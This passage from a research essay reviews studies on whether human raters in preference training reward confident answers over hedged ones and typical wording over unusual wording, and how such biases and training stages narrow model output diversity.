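The audit can't show that raters disliked hedging itself, because hedged answers are also wrong more often. In an experiment in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and their unhedged answers 40% of the time. Suppose raters cared only about accuracy, always recognised the right answer, and tossed a coin when both answers were right or both were wrong. They would choose the hedged answer only 38% of the time if the errors in the two answers were independent. That is a larger penalty than in Zhou and colleagues' data, even though these raters ignore tone. Real raters miss many errors, and the error rates come from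 different models and questions, but accuracy alone could plausibly produce the whole difference.

The hedged answer can also be the more accurate one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations rated by people from many backgrounds. Someone asked for the name of South Africa's president. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years earlier. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer. A count of weakeners would record this as a win for hedging, although the plain answer was wrong.

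Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, audited 10,000 conversations from the voting website Chatbot Arena. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which answer in each pair showed more of various traits, and the researchers compared its judgements with the visitors' votes. Their measure, called strength, is

strength = (agreement beyond chance) × (share of pairs in which the trait favours one answer)

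Strength runs from −1 to 1. Making more confident statements had a strength of 0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. If one answer was more confident than the other in every pair, a strength of 0.10 would mean that the more confident answer won 55% of the time. If the answers differed in confidence in only half the pairs, the more confident answer would have won 60% of those. Formatting and length had stronger effects, at 0.17 and 0.16. The preference for confidence was similar in PRISM.

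Accuracy is again a problem, because factual correctness scored 0.11 and Gemini tended to label the same answers as both confident and correct. People also found confidence hard to judge. Two authors labelled about 100 pairs by hand, and when both thought the answers differed in confidence, they agreed on which was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with an average of 88% across ten traits.

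Setting aside questions that have a correct answer reduces the influence of accuracy. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven collections of paired answers. They used software that finds recurring differences between the answers in a pair without a list of traits to look for. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. Four of their results concern confidence.

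| Collection | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point |

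The drop of 14 points is much bigger than anything in Zhou and colleagues' audit, but it covers both honest doubt and dodging the question. The PRISM result points the other way, but PRISM concentrates on controversial subjects, where a chatbot that states firm opinions may seem biased. PRISM raters also disliked answers that declined to give a personal opinion, by 14 points, so they weren't simply rewarding caution. This is compatible with Findeis and colleagues' finding that PRISM raters favour confidence, since stating a fact confidently is different from giving a firm opinion on abortion.

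Unlike these human raters, AI judges can favor hedged answers. In one dataset with images, the answers AI judges preferred contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the ones they rejected (*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

### Experiments that add the hedge

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by deciding which answers to hedge. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner and accepted or rejected its contributions. In one condition, the researchers added hedges to every turn where the AI was wrong and to no others. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct turns went from 79% to 74%, a change that was not statistically significant.

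The hedges in that condition depended on knowing the truth, which a real model wouldn't know. In another condition, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall, but neither drop was statistically significant. With so few hedged turns, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so this is weak evidence that hedging doesn't lower acceptance.

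Hedges can also help people while making them trust an answer less. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which a language model answered search questions. First-person hedges lowered users' confidence in the model's answers and their willingness to act on them, but made the users' own answers more accurate. If those users had rated the model by how much they trusted it, they would have marked it down for wording that helped them. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment on science news by Ratcliff and Wicke, in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect.

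In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and language models tried to steer quiz-takers towards particular answers. The models were more persuasive, and the humans used hedging words about 40% more often. The researchers suggest that quiz-takers may have trusted the more confident style, but the humans and the models differed in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much confidence mattered.

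Acceptance, trust and persuasion are indirect evidence about ratings. To measure the hedging penalty directly, researchers could ask raters to choose between "It's probably the battery" and "It's the battery", with half the diagnoses wrong in each version. Both versions would be equally accurate, so any consistent preference would have to come from the wording.

### Is certainty rewarded, or doubt punished?

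Adding "It's definitely the battery" to that experiment would show whether raters are rewarding certainty or punishing doubt. If they reward certainty, they should rate "definitely" above the plain statement. If they punish doubt, they should rate the plain statement above "probably", whether or not they rate "definitely" any higher.

Comparisons of "more confident" with "less confident" answers can't distinguish these possibilities. The bonus for confidence on Chatbot Arena, for example, could come entirely from plain answers beating hedged ones. Likewise, the definitive answers on Reddit may have won only because they contained no hedges.

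The studies that separate a penalty for doubt from a bonus for confidence mostly point to the penalty. Zhou and colleagues' participants treated plain statements almost like strengtheners, and in the preference data, raters liked strengtheners slightly less than plain text. Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model, which scored plain statements highest and weakeners lowest. Hosking and colleagues' assertive instruction raised quality scores a little, but it asked for persuasive, knowledgeable writing as well as a confident tone. The evidence is therefore better for a penalty than for a bonus, though refusals, evasions and mistakes surely account for some of the apparent penalty.

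Raters with this preference would teach a model to drop "probably" more than to add "definitely". If people treat a plain statement as nearly certain, telling the driver "It's the battery" overstates a 70% chance almost as much as saying "It's definitely the battery". A developer who checked the model only for boastful wording would miss this overstatement.

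## Why raters lean on confidence, and whether they are wrong to

One argument against one-shot ratings is that raters often can't check whether an answer is right, so they judge it by what they can see, such as its length, fluency and tone. The argument also assumes that raters take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. If all this is true, a confident wrong answer will often beat a hesitant right one.

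The argument also holds only if tone is a poor guide to accuracy. If confident answers are right more often than hedged ones, it makes sense for a rater who can't check the answers to prefer the confident ones.

### Judging answers without checking them

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how well people judge answers they can't check. About half of their 266 misconceptions came from an existing truthfulness test and a podcast about bad health advice, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. For each misconception, a language model wrote one reply that agreed with it and another that corrected it and explained the mistake. The agreeing reply was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. Five crowdworkers then chose between the two replies without the internet or any other way to check facts.

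The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, those to which Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so wanting to be agreed with can't easily explain their mistakes, though some may have shared the false beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the persuasive error higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the error, but the error still won for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. True answers seem to gain a lot from reasons a reader can follow. The replies differed in content and argument as well as tone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the persuasion came from sounding sure. It does support the idea that raters miss errors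 in subjects they don't know well.

Developers can avoid some of these cases. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip items that required expertise they lacked. This instruction works only if contractors notice what they don't know, and seeing a ready-made answer can make that harder to notice.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants also had access to advice from an AI system, and the researchers had chosen questions that the system almost always got wrong.

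In one experiment, participants without advice declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask for it. In the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, access to advice lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. People with advice gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested.

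A rater also has a fluent answer on the screen before forming a view. But Marcoccia and colleagues didn't vary how sure the AI sounded, so their results show only that people defer to an available answer. Their participants also saw just one piece of advice per question, and the researchers suggest that a single decisive answer removes the conflict between sources that might otherwise make someone pause. A rater comparing two answers that blame different car parts would face some of that conflict, and so might be more careful than these participants.

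### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) tested it in three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had stated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident and made judgements that were too extreme.

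In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, who they thought knew more. In the third, through the heuristic, the adviser's confidence also affected how many times the students thought the adviser had correctly said whether a stock was more likely than not to rise.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) challenges the idea that people want false certainty. An adviser can sound unsure of their own knowledge, or can confidently say that an outcome is uncertain. Most earlier work hadn't separated the two, so Gaertig and Simmons did in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In many of these, people received advice about that day's basketball or baseball games and predicted the results. The advice was always good, because it came from betting markets.

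Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants judged how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results for different wordings.

| Wording | How participants rated it |
|---|---|
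| "I am very confident that…" | Better than the same advice without these words |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Better than "The Chicago Cubs will win" |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same as a certain prediction |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Worse than a certain prediction |
| "I am not sure, but…" | Worse than confident advice |

Other studies in the series asked participants to choose between two advisers, as raters do in a one-shot comparison. One adviser predicted a result with certainty and the other gave an approximate chance. More than four in five participants chose the adviser who gave the approximate chance, whether that was the second adviser (82.4%) or the first (83.8%).

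Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested numerical forecasts with and without a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value. In all but one of their studies, people were more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own when it included an interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

If raters treated car trouble like baseball, they would like "There's a 70% chance it's the battery" at least as much as "It's the battery". But they would mark down "It's probably the battery", which expresses the same kind of uncertainty less precisely. This may be because a percentage suggests that the answerer has worked out the odds. People usually hedge in conversation with words like "probably", so these results don't rule out that raters penalize hedging in ordinary chatbot answers.

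Predicting baseball games also differs from answering many questions people ask chatbots. Everyone knows tonight's winner is uncertain, so a flat prediction may sound foolish. But the capital of Mauritania is a settled fact, and "There's a 70% chance it's Nouakchott" would show that the answerer doesn't know it. The faulty car is in between, because the fault already exists but neither the driver nor the chatbot can see it. People might therefore be less receptive to percentages in answers to factual questions than in forecasts.

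Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. This is hard to accept in full, because both of Price and Stone's advisers gave likelihoods and the students still preferred the more extreme one. In one of Gaertig and Simmons's own studies, people also preferred uncertain advice over certain advice more strongly when the stated probability was higher. Together, the findings suggest that a chatbot wouldn't need to say "definitely" to please raters, but it might get higher ratings by saying "90%" when the evidence supports 70%.

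Credibility can also depend on the subject of the sentence. The 2024 *Cognition* paper *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* states its finding in its title. Both phrases are strengtheners, so a study that counts them together could miss the difference.

### When following the confident answer makes sense

People can reasonably use confidence as a cue if confident answers are more likely to be right. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested nine language models on 284 four-option multiple-choice exam questions. Answers with strengtheners (words expressing certainty) were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners (words expressing doubt) 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Confidence was therefore informative, even though nearly half the confident answers were wrong.

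Suppose a rater sees one confident and one hedged answer, and their errors are independent. The four possible results then have these probabilities.

| | Hedged answer right | Hedged answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident answer right** | 17% | 36% |
| **Confident answer wrong** | 15% | 32% |

The choice affects accuracy only when exactly one answer is right, which happens in about 51% of pairs. In those pairs, the chance that the confident answer is the right one is

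(0.53 × 0.68) / (0.53 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.47) ≈ 0.71

A rater with no other information would therefore do well to follow the confident answer, which is right in 53% of all pairs, compared with 42.5% for an answer chosen by coin toss. The error rates from *Wrong with Confidence* give a similar figure of 73%.

Raters who favour answers that agree with the user may be partly following accuracy, much like raters who favour confidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in three collections of preference data, the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

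The 71% figure depends heavily on the two answers being right or wrong independently of each other, but two answers to the same question share its difficulty. Suppose models get 60% of easy questions and 25% of hard ones right, whatever tone they use. If 80% of the confident answers are to easy questions and 80% of the hedged answers are to hard ones, 53% of confident answers and 32% of hedged answers will be right, as in Zhou and colleagues' test. But for any single question, the two answers are equally likely to be right, so choosing the confident one is no better than tossing a coin. The 60%, 25% and 80% figures are invented, and models do differ in what they know, so the true figure for two answers to one question probably lies between 50% and 71%.

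Most of the marked answers in the test also came from prompts that asked the models to express their certainty. The words models use without such a request could be a better or worse guide to their accuracy.

The defence fails completely when the two answers have the same content. "It's definitely the battery" and "It's probably the battery" give the same diagnosis, so choosing by tone can't get the driver a better one. If there is a 70% chance that the battery is at fault, "probably" is more accurate. A rater who prefers "definitely" is then rewarding an overstatement, even if the battery turns out to be at fault. Developers often draw several answers from one model, so pairs with the same content and different wording are probably common.

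Training can also make confidence a less useful cue to accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' test, about 20% of answers contained strengtheners (expressions of certainty) and 14% contained weakeners (expressions of uncertainty). If training replaced every weakener with a strengthener and changed nothing else, confident answers would be right about 44% of the time instead of 53%. If a rater compared one of these answers with a hedged answer from a model without this training, and exactly one of the two was right, it would be the confident one 63% of the time instead of 71%, again assuming independence. If every answer sounded confident, raters could not use tone to judge which was right.

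Raters in one-shot comparisons never learn which answer was right, so they couldn't notice if confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy. They would keep giving it the weight it once deserved. Each rater's choice may have been reasonable, but developers who train a model on thousands of those choices can still produce one that sounds sure when it is wrong.

### Stakes, tools and instructions

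Paying people for accuracy can make them less willing to follow bad advice. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". When AI advice was available, these stakes raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points, for example from 11% to 16%. In the two experiments where participants could choose whether to see the advice, those with money at stake also asked for advice less often.

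Small stakes solved only part of the problem. In one experiment, they raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% among people with access to advice, but people with neither access nor stakes gave that answer 32% of the time. The improvement in accuracy still suggests that some participants could have ignored the bad advice all along but needed a reason to. A one-shot rater has no such reason, because nobody compares the rater's choice with the truth.

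Tools for checking answers help only if raters use them. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could search the web and still missed most of the errors in assertive text. If the confident tone persuaded them that they didn't need to search, more tools would do little to catch errors in the answers that most needed checking. Raters who know the subject should rely less on tone because they have less need of other cues, which is also why easier misconceptions reduced that reliance in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

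Instructions to raters may even reverse the preference. OpenAI told the contractors behind its 2022 models to reward "epistemic humility", and the resulting model sometimes hedged too much. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the example of a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, listed factors such as the size of the cannonball, and only then gave some likely outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. According to the paper, the pumpkin would likely explode completely.

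They suspect that the contractors tended to reward hedged answers because of the instruction, and that the reward model learned this preference. But they didn't train a comparison model without the instruction, and although they noticed excessive hedging, they didn't measure how often it occurred. The example is also closer to vagueness than to an honest hedge, since the reply gave little idea of which outcome was most likely. An instruction to value humility might therefore produce "Many things can stop a car from starting" when the developers wanted "It's probably the battery". Raters would need to be told when doubt is appropriate as well as encouraged to accept it.

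### Seeing answers side by side or alone

Raters may judge an answer differently when they see it beside another than when they see it alone. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) studied this effect with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger one. Students who saw only the smaller one offered more than students who saw only the larger one, though this difference was only weakly significant.

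Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. Most students had no idea whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but they knew that a torn cover was bad. Hard-to-judge qualities influence people less when they see an option alone (separate evaluation) than when they see options side by side (joint evaluation).

Another experiment measured this difficulty directly. When students saw only one candidate, they would pay more for a programmer with good university grades, but when they saw both, they would pay more for the one with greater experience in an unfamiliar computer language. They also rated how well they could judge each quality on a four-point scale, with averages of 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience.

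The theory can predict either a larger or a smaller preference for confidence when raters compare answers side by side. Accuracy is hard to judge alone, and a second answer that names a different part may prompt the rater to think harder, which would give accuracy more weight. But the difference between "It's the battery" and "It's probably the battery" is also easy to overlook unless the two are side by side. Researchers could find out which effect is likely to be stronger by asking raters how well they can judge each quality alone, as Hsee did.

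An experiment by Hsee (1998) suggests that raters might judge a careful answer more favorably when they can compare it with another. People who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but people who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Similarly, a rater who sees only "It's probably the battery, though a worn starter motor can make the same noise" might treat its doubt as a flaw. If the rater also saw "It's the battery", they could see that the longer answer gives the same diagnosis and adds something useful.

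The evidence on language model answers is less direct. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in 500 pairs. The scores and the comparisons gave different results for about 59% of the pairs. One method produced a tie and the other a winner in 45% of the pairs, and the two methods chose opposite winners in only 14%. Annotators who did the same comparisons agreed with one another only about 63% of the time, so ordinary disagreement between annotators could explain much of the difference between methods.

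Bansal and colleagues suggest that people favour dense answers when scoring them one at a time and accurate answers when comparing them. But in an example they describe, annotators comparing answers preferred one because it was dense, while others who scored that answer on its own gave it a low score partly because it was dense. The study didn't measure how confident the answers sounded.

Side-by-side judgement did better than rubric scoring in *JudgmentBench* (2026), which used outputs created with a known order of quality. Annotators favoured the better output 67% of the time when they compared outputs, while the better output scored higher 54% of the time when they rated each one against a rubric (a list of criteria). Comparisons also took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubrics. Seeing the outputs together was not the only difference between the methods, because a rubric also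 makes annotators split their judgement into parts.

Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that preference reversals between joint and separate evaluation don't establish which is more reliable. The closest evidence on confidence comes from Gaertig and Simmons, who found that people liked numerical uncertainty both when they rated one adviser and when they chose between two. Collecting ratings one at a time would therefore not obviously reduce the preference for confident answers.

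### Unstable judgements

Some ratings may not reflect a settled preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same answers again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had originally found one answer much better, but only 59% of the time (17 of 29 comparisons) when they had found it slightly better. Raters choosing between a plain answer and a mildly hedged one probably often find one only slightly better.

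In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in existing data, including the PRISM dataset. They found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated two very similar exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The median annotator was inconsistent in 56% of such cases, but that figure gives someone with very few cases as much weight as someone with many. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

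Another annotator gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came to mind. A hedged diagnosis might also get inconsistent scores from the same rater, since "probably" can seem honest at one moment and unhelpful at the next.

Purely random changes of mind would weaken a preference for confidence without removing it. Suppose raters choose a plain answer over a hedged one 55% of the time when they pay attention, but pick at random in 40% of comparisons. The plain answer then wins 53% of the time. With enough comparisons, a reward model could still learn this small advantage, and at β = 0.05 the optimal policy would multiply the plain answer's odds by about 11, compared with about 55 without the random choices.

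Inconsistency isn't always random, though. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated harmful prompts about 13 points lower for harm on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. If inconsistent raters also relied more on tone, collecting more of their judgements would make it easier for a reward model to learn the preference for confidence. Researchers could test whether they do by showing the same raters the same hedged and plain answers twice.

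## Do raters prefer unusual answers?

Raters might also prefer an unusual answer for its content, choosing the starter motor over the battery even when both answers sound equally sure. Researchers have rarely tested this directly. They have more often studied unusual wording, which is easier to measure because a language model can compute how probable a text is.

An answer can be unusual in its content or in its wording. If a car won't start, "It's the starter motor" is a less common diagnosis in ordinary words, while "Your battery has gone to meet its maker" is the usual diagnosis in unusual words. A rater who likes familiar wording would favour the first, while one who likes consensus content would favour the second.

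### A preference for typical wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text. They cite psychological research in which familiar, easily processed statements seemed truer and better to people. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a base model, one trained only to predict text. The noise term ε is the same for every answer to a prompt. If α is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

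Zhang and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, an early NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same prompt and correctness score. They then tested whether the more helpful answer tended to be more typical, measured by its average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness score.

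Answers that are equally correct can still differ in quality. A garbled answer is both improbable and unhelpful, so some of α may reflect a reasonable dislike of bad writing. The regression also had no term for length, which could matter because later tokens are often easier to predict than early ones and raters tend to like longer answers.

HelpSteer's raters also scored answers individually, and the researchers paired them afterwards. To study direct comparisons, they looked at OpenAI's collection of summaries. Raters preferred the summary that was more probable under the base model about 52% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. The tendency was stronger in HelpSteer2, at about 56% to 61%. Neither range adjusts for quality.

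Typicality mostly measures wording, which is a bigger limitation for the title question. Suppose a base model gives "battery" a 70% chance and "starter motor" 30% at the point where an answer names the faulty part, and the rest of the answer is equally probable either way. The two answers' log-probabilities then differ by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which is less than 0.01 per token in a 100-token answer. With α at 0.57, the battery answer would win only 50.1% of comparisons. Raters could therefore strongly prefer consensus diagnoses, or unusual ones, with almost no effect on this measure.

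### From a taste for typical text to a narrower model

The optimum of RLHF training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). If the reward includes a bonus for typicality, the optimum becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β) × exp(α log π_ref(y | x)/β)

The last factor equals π_ref(y | x) raised to the power α/β, so it combines with the first:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

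The noise term is the same for every answer, so it cancels. When several answers are equally good, only the exponent γ determines how their shares change. Any γ above 1 makes the most common answer more common and the rare ones rarer, which Zhang and colleagues call sharpening.

The fitted α of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole text. For jokes of equal length, α therefore has to be divided by the number of tokens. If β is 0.05, γ is 1.57 for 20-token jokes and 1.11 for 100-token jokes. Without the division, γ would be 12.4. If a base model chose among three equally funny coffee jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a γ that high would make the model tell the first joke almost every time.

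| | Base model | 100 tokens, γ = 1.11 | 20 tokens, γ = 1.57 | Without the correction, γ = 12.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 50% | 52% | 59% | 99.8% |
| Joke B | 30% | 29% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Joke C | 20% | 19% | 14% | about 0% |

By the same calculation, a base model that blamed the battery in 70% of its 100-token answers would do so in 72% after training. Training would change writing style much more, because small differences in typicality add up over many tokens. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival is preferred at odds of 1.42 to 1, and the optimal policy at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of producing it rather than the rival by 1.42²⁰, or about 1,100. A bias of this size could therefore drive out eccentric prose while barely changing which diagnosis the model gives.

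### Where models lose their variety

Trained models do repeat themselves. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model told the same joke about a mugged coffee all five times they asked for one. When they instead asked for five jokes with a probability for each, they got five different ones. Asking this way increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across their creative writing tasks, so training hadn't erased the alternatives.

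A chatbot could become repetitive even if its raters were unbiased. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that the training objective can itself favour a narrow range of answers under common settings, such as a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the answers from Olmo 3, an openly released model family, were at each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

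| Version | Imitating example answers | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions lost the most while being trained to imitate examples, before any training on preference pairs. The Think version's examples came from only two other models, which may explain its steeper loss. Instruct lost 23 points at the preference stage, but that is weak evidence of human taste because a GPT model judged some of its pairs.

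Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit.

In story writing, the Think version's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another. The trained model told much the same story in many different words. A bias toward typical phrasing can't easily explain this, so something else, perhaps the narrow set of examples, must have reduced the range of content.

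A model whose answers become less varied doesn't necessarily move closer to the informed consensus. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

Training can also leave a model too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared how often two answers from a model match with how often two answers from people match. Their collision ratio is

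R = (sum of the model's squared answer probabilities) / (sum of people's squared answer probabilities)

If 70% of mechanics say battery and 30% say starter motor, two mechanics picked at random give the same answer 58% of the time. Two answers from a model that always says battery match 100% of the time, so R, the model's match rate divided by the mechanics', is 1.72. A model that gives each answer half the time has R = 0.86, even though it answers starter motor more often than mechanics do.

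On three opinion surveys, three of the four models that Skobelev and colleagues tested began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After imitating roughly 3,000 or more human responses, all four had ratios within 10% of 1. On programming tasks, two models began with more variety than human programmers and two with less, and imitating human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. Some small models that the researchers built from scratch with little data still had excess variety after training. These experiments used imitation rather than ratings, but they show that training doesn't have to make models uniform.

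### Do AI judges learn to like predictable stories?

If preference training makes a model write predictably, it might also make the model favor predictable writing when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from every stage of each family's training wrote stories for ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family.

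The writing did become more predictable. A story's surprise is its average negative log-probability per token, computed with the other family's base model. Surprise was 7% to 9% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models' stories than for the base model's, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr's.

Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how much a judge's chance of picking a story as "better" depended on the difference in surprise between the two stories, allowing for length. The judging hardly changed, and no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are compatible with growth of up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

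Those bounds leave room for a modest effect, and the evidence comes from only ten prompts and two small model families. Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories could be mistaken for a preference for the later model's stories. The untrained OLMo-2 judge already favored predictable stories by about 2.6 points, which suggests that this preference can exist without any preference training.

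*Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives more reason to think that familiarity affects AI judges. The judges favoured answers from their own model family, and this effect shrank by 61% once the analysis included the probability each judge assigned to each answer. Familiarity could explain much of the favouritism, although the researchers leave open whether it is the cause.

Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies whose words they had scrambled. One trained Zephyr judge picked the intact story as "better" 88% of the time, but picked the scrambled copy as "more creative" 87% of the time. This is a clear preference for the unusual, but the judge's choices for "more creative" apparently reflected only how strange the text was.

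The researchers also tried to build pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, and largely failed. They rated eight pairs themselves without knowing which story in each was more predictable. In six pairs, they thought the more predictable story was both better and more creative. Three of the eight less predictable stories contradicted themselves badly. In one, a river was both on the map and missing from it. Two raters and eight pairs are too few to establish a general preference, but the exercise shows how easily a dislike of incoherence can be mistaken for a dislike of originality.

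### Answers far from the rater's own view

Research on advice comes closer to unusual content. In a typical experiment, people estimate a number, see someone else's estimate, and may then revise their own. The weight they give the advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is how far a person moves their estimate toward an adviser's, as a share of the gap between the two. If a driver expects a repair to cost $200, hears $400 from a mechanic and changes the estimate to $260, the weight is 60/200, or 30%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 32% when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

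Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, gave students two, four or eight other students' estimates of when historical events had happened, and paid them a bonus for accuracy. The students tended to ignore the estimates furthest from their own and combine the rest. They would have been more accurate if they had instead ignored the estimates furthest from the group's consensus.

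The two rules can have opposite effects on an outlier answer. As an invented example, suppose raters choose the diagnosis that matches their own first guess 65% of the time. If 70% of them initially suspect the battery, the battery answer wins 56% of comparisons. If instead 60% hold a popular misconception, the misconception beats the informed consensus 53% of the time. The same habit lowers the outlier's win rate in the first case and the consensus answer's in the second. A rater with no opinion about cars would not have this reason to favour either answer.

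In six later experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*) found that people gave less weight to advice that was very far from their own estimate, but also to advice that was very close to it. People often saw no need to adjust for a small difference, though close advice did make them more confident in their original answer. Distant advice changed people's estimates by a larger absolute amount than close advice did, even when they gave it less weight.

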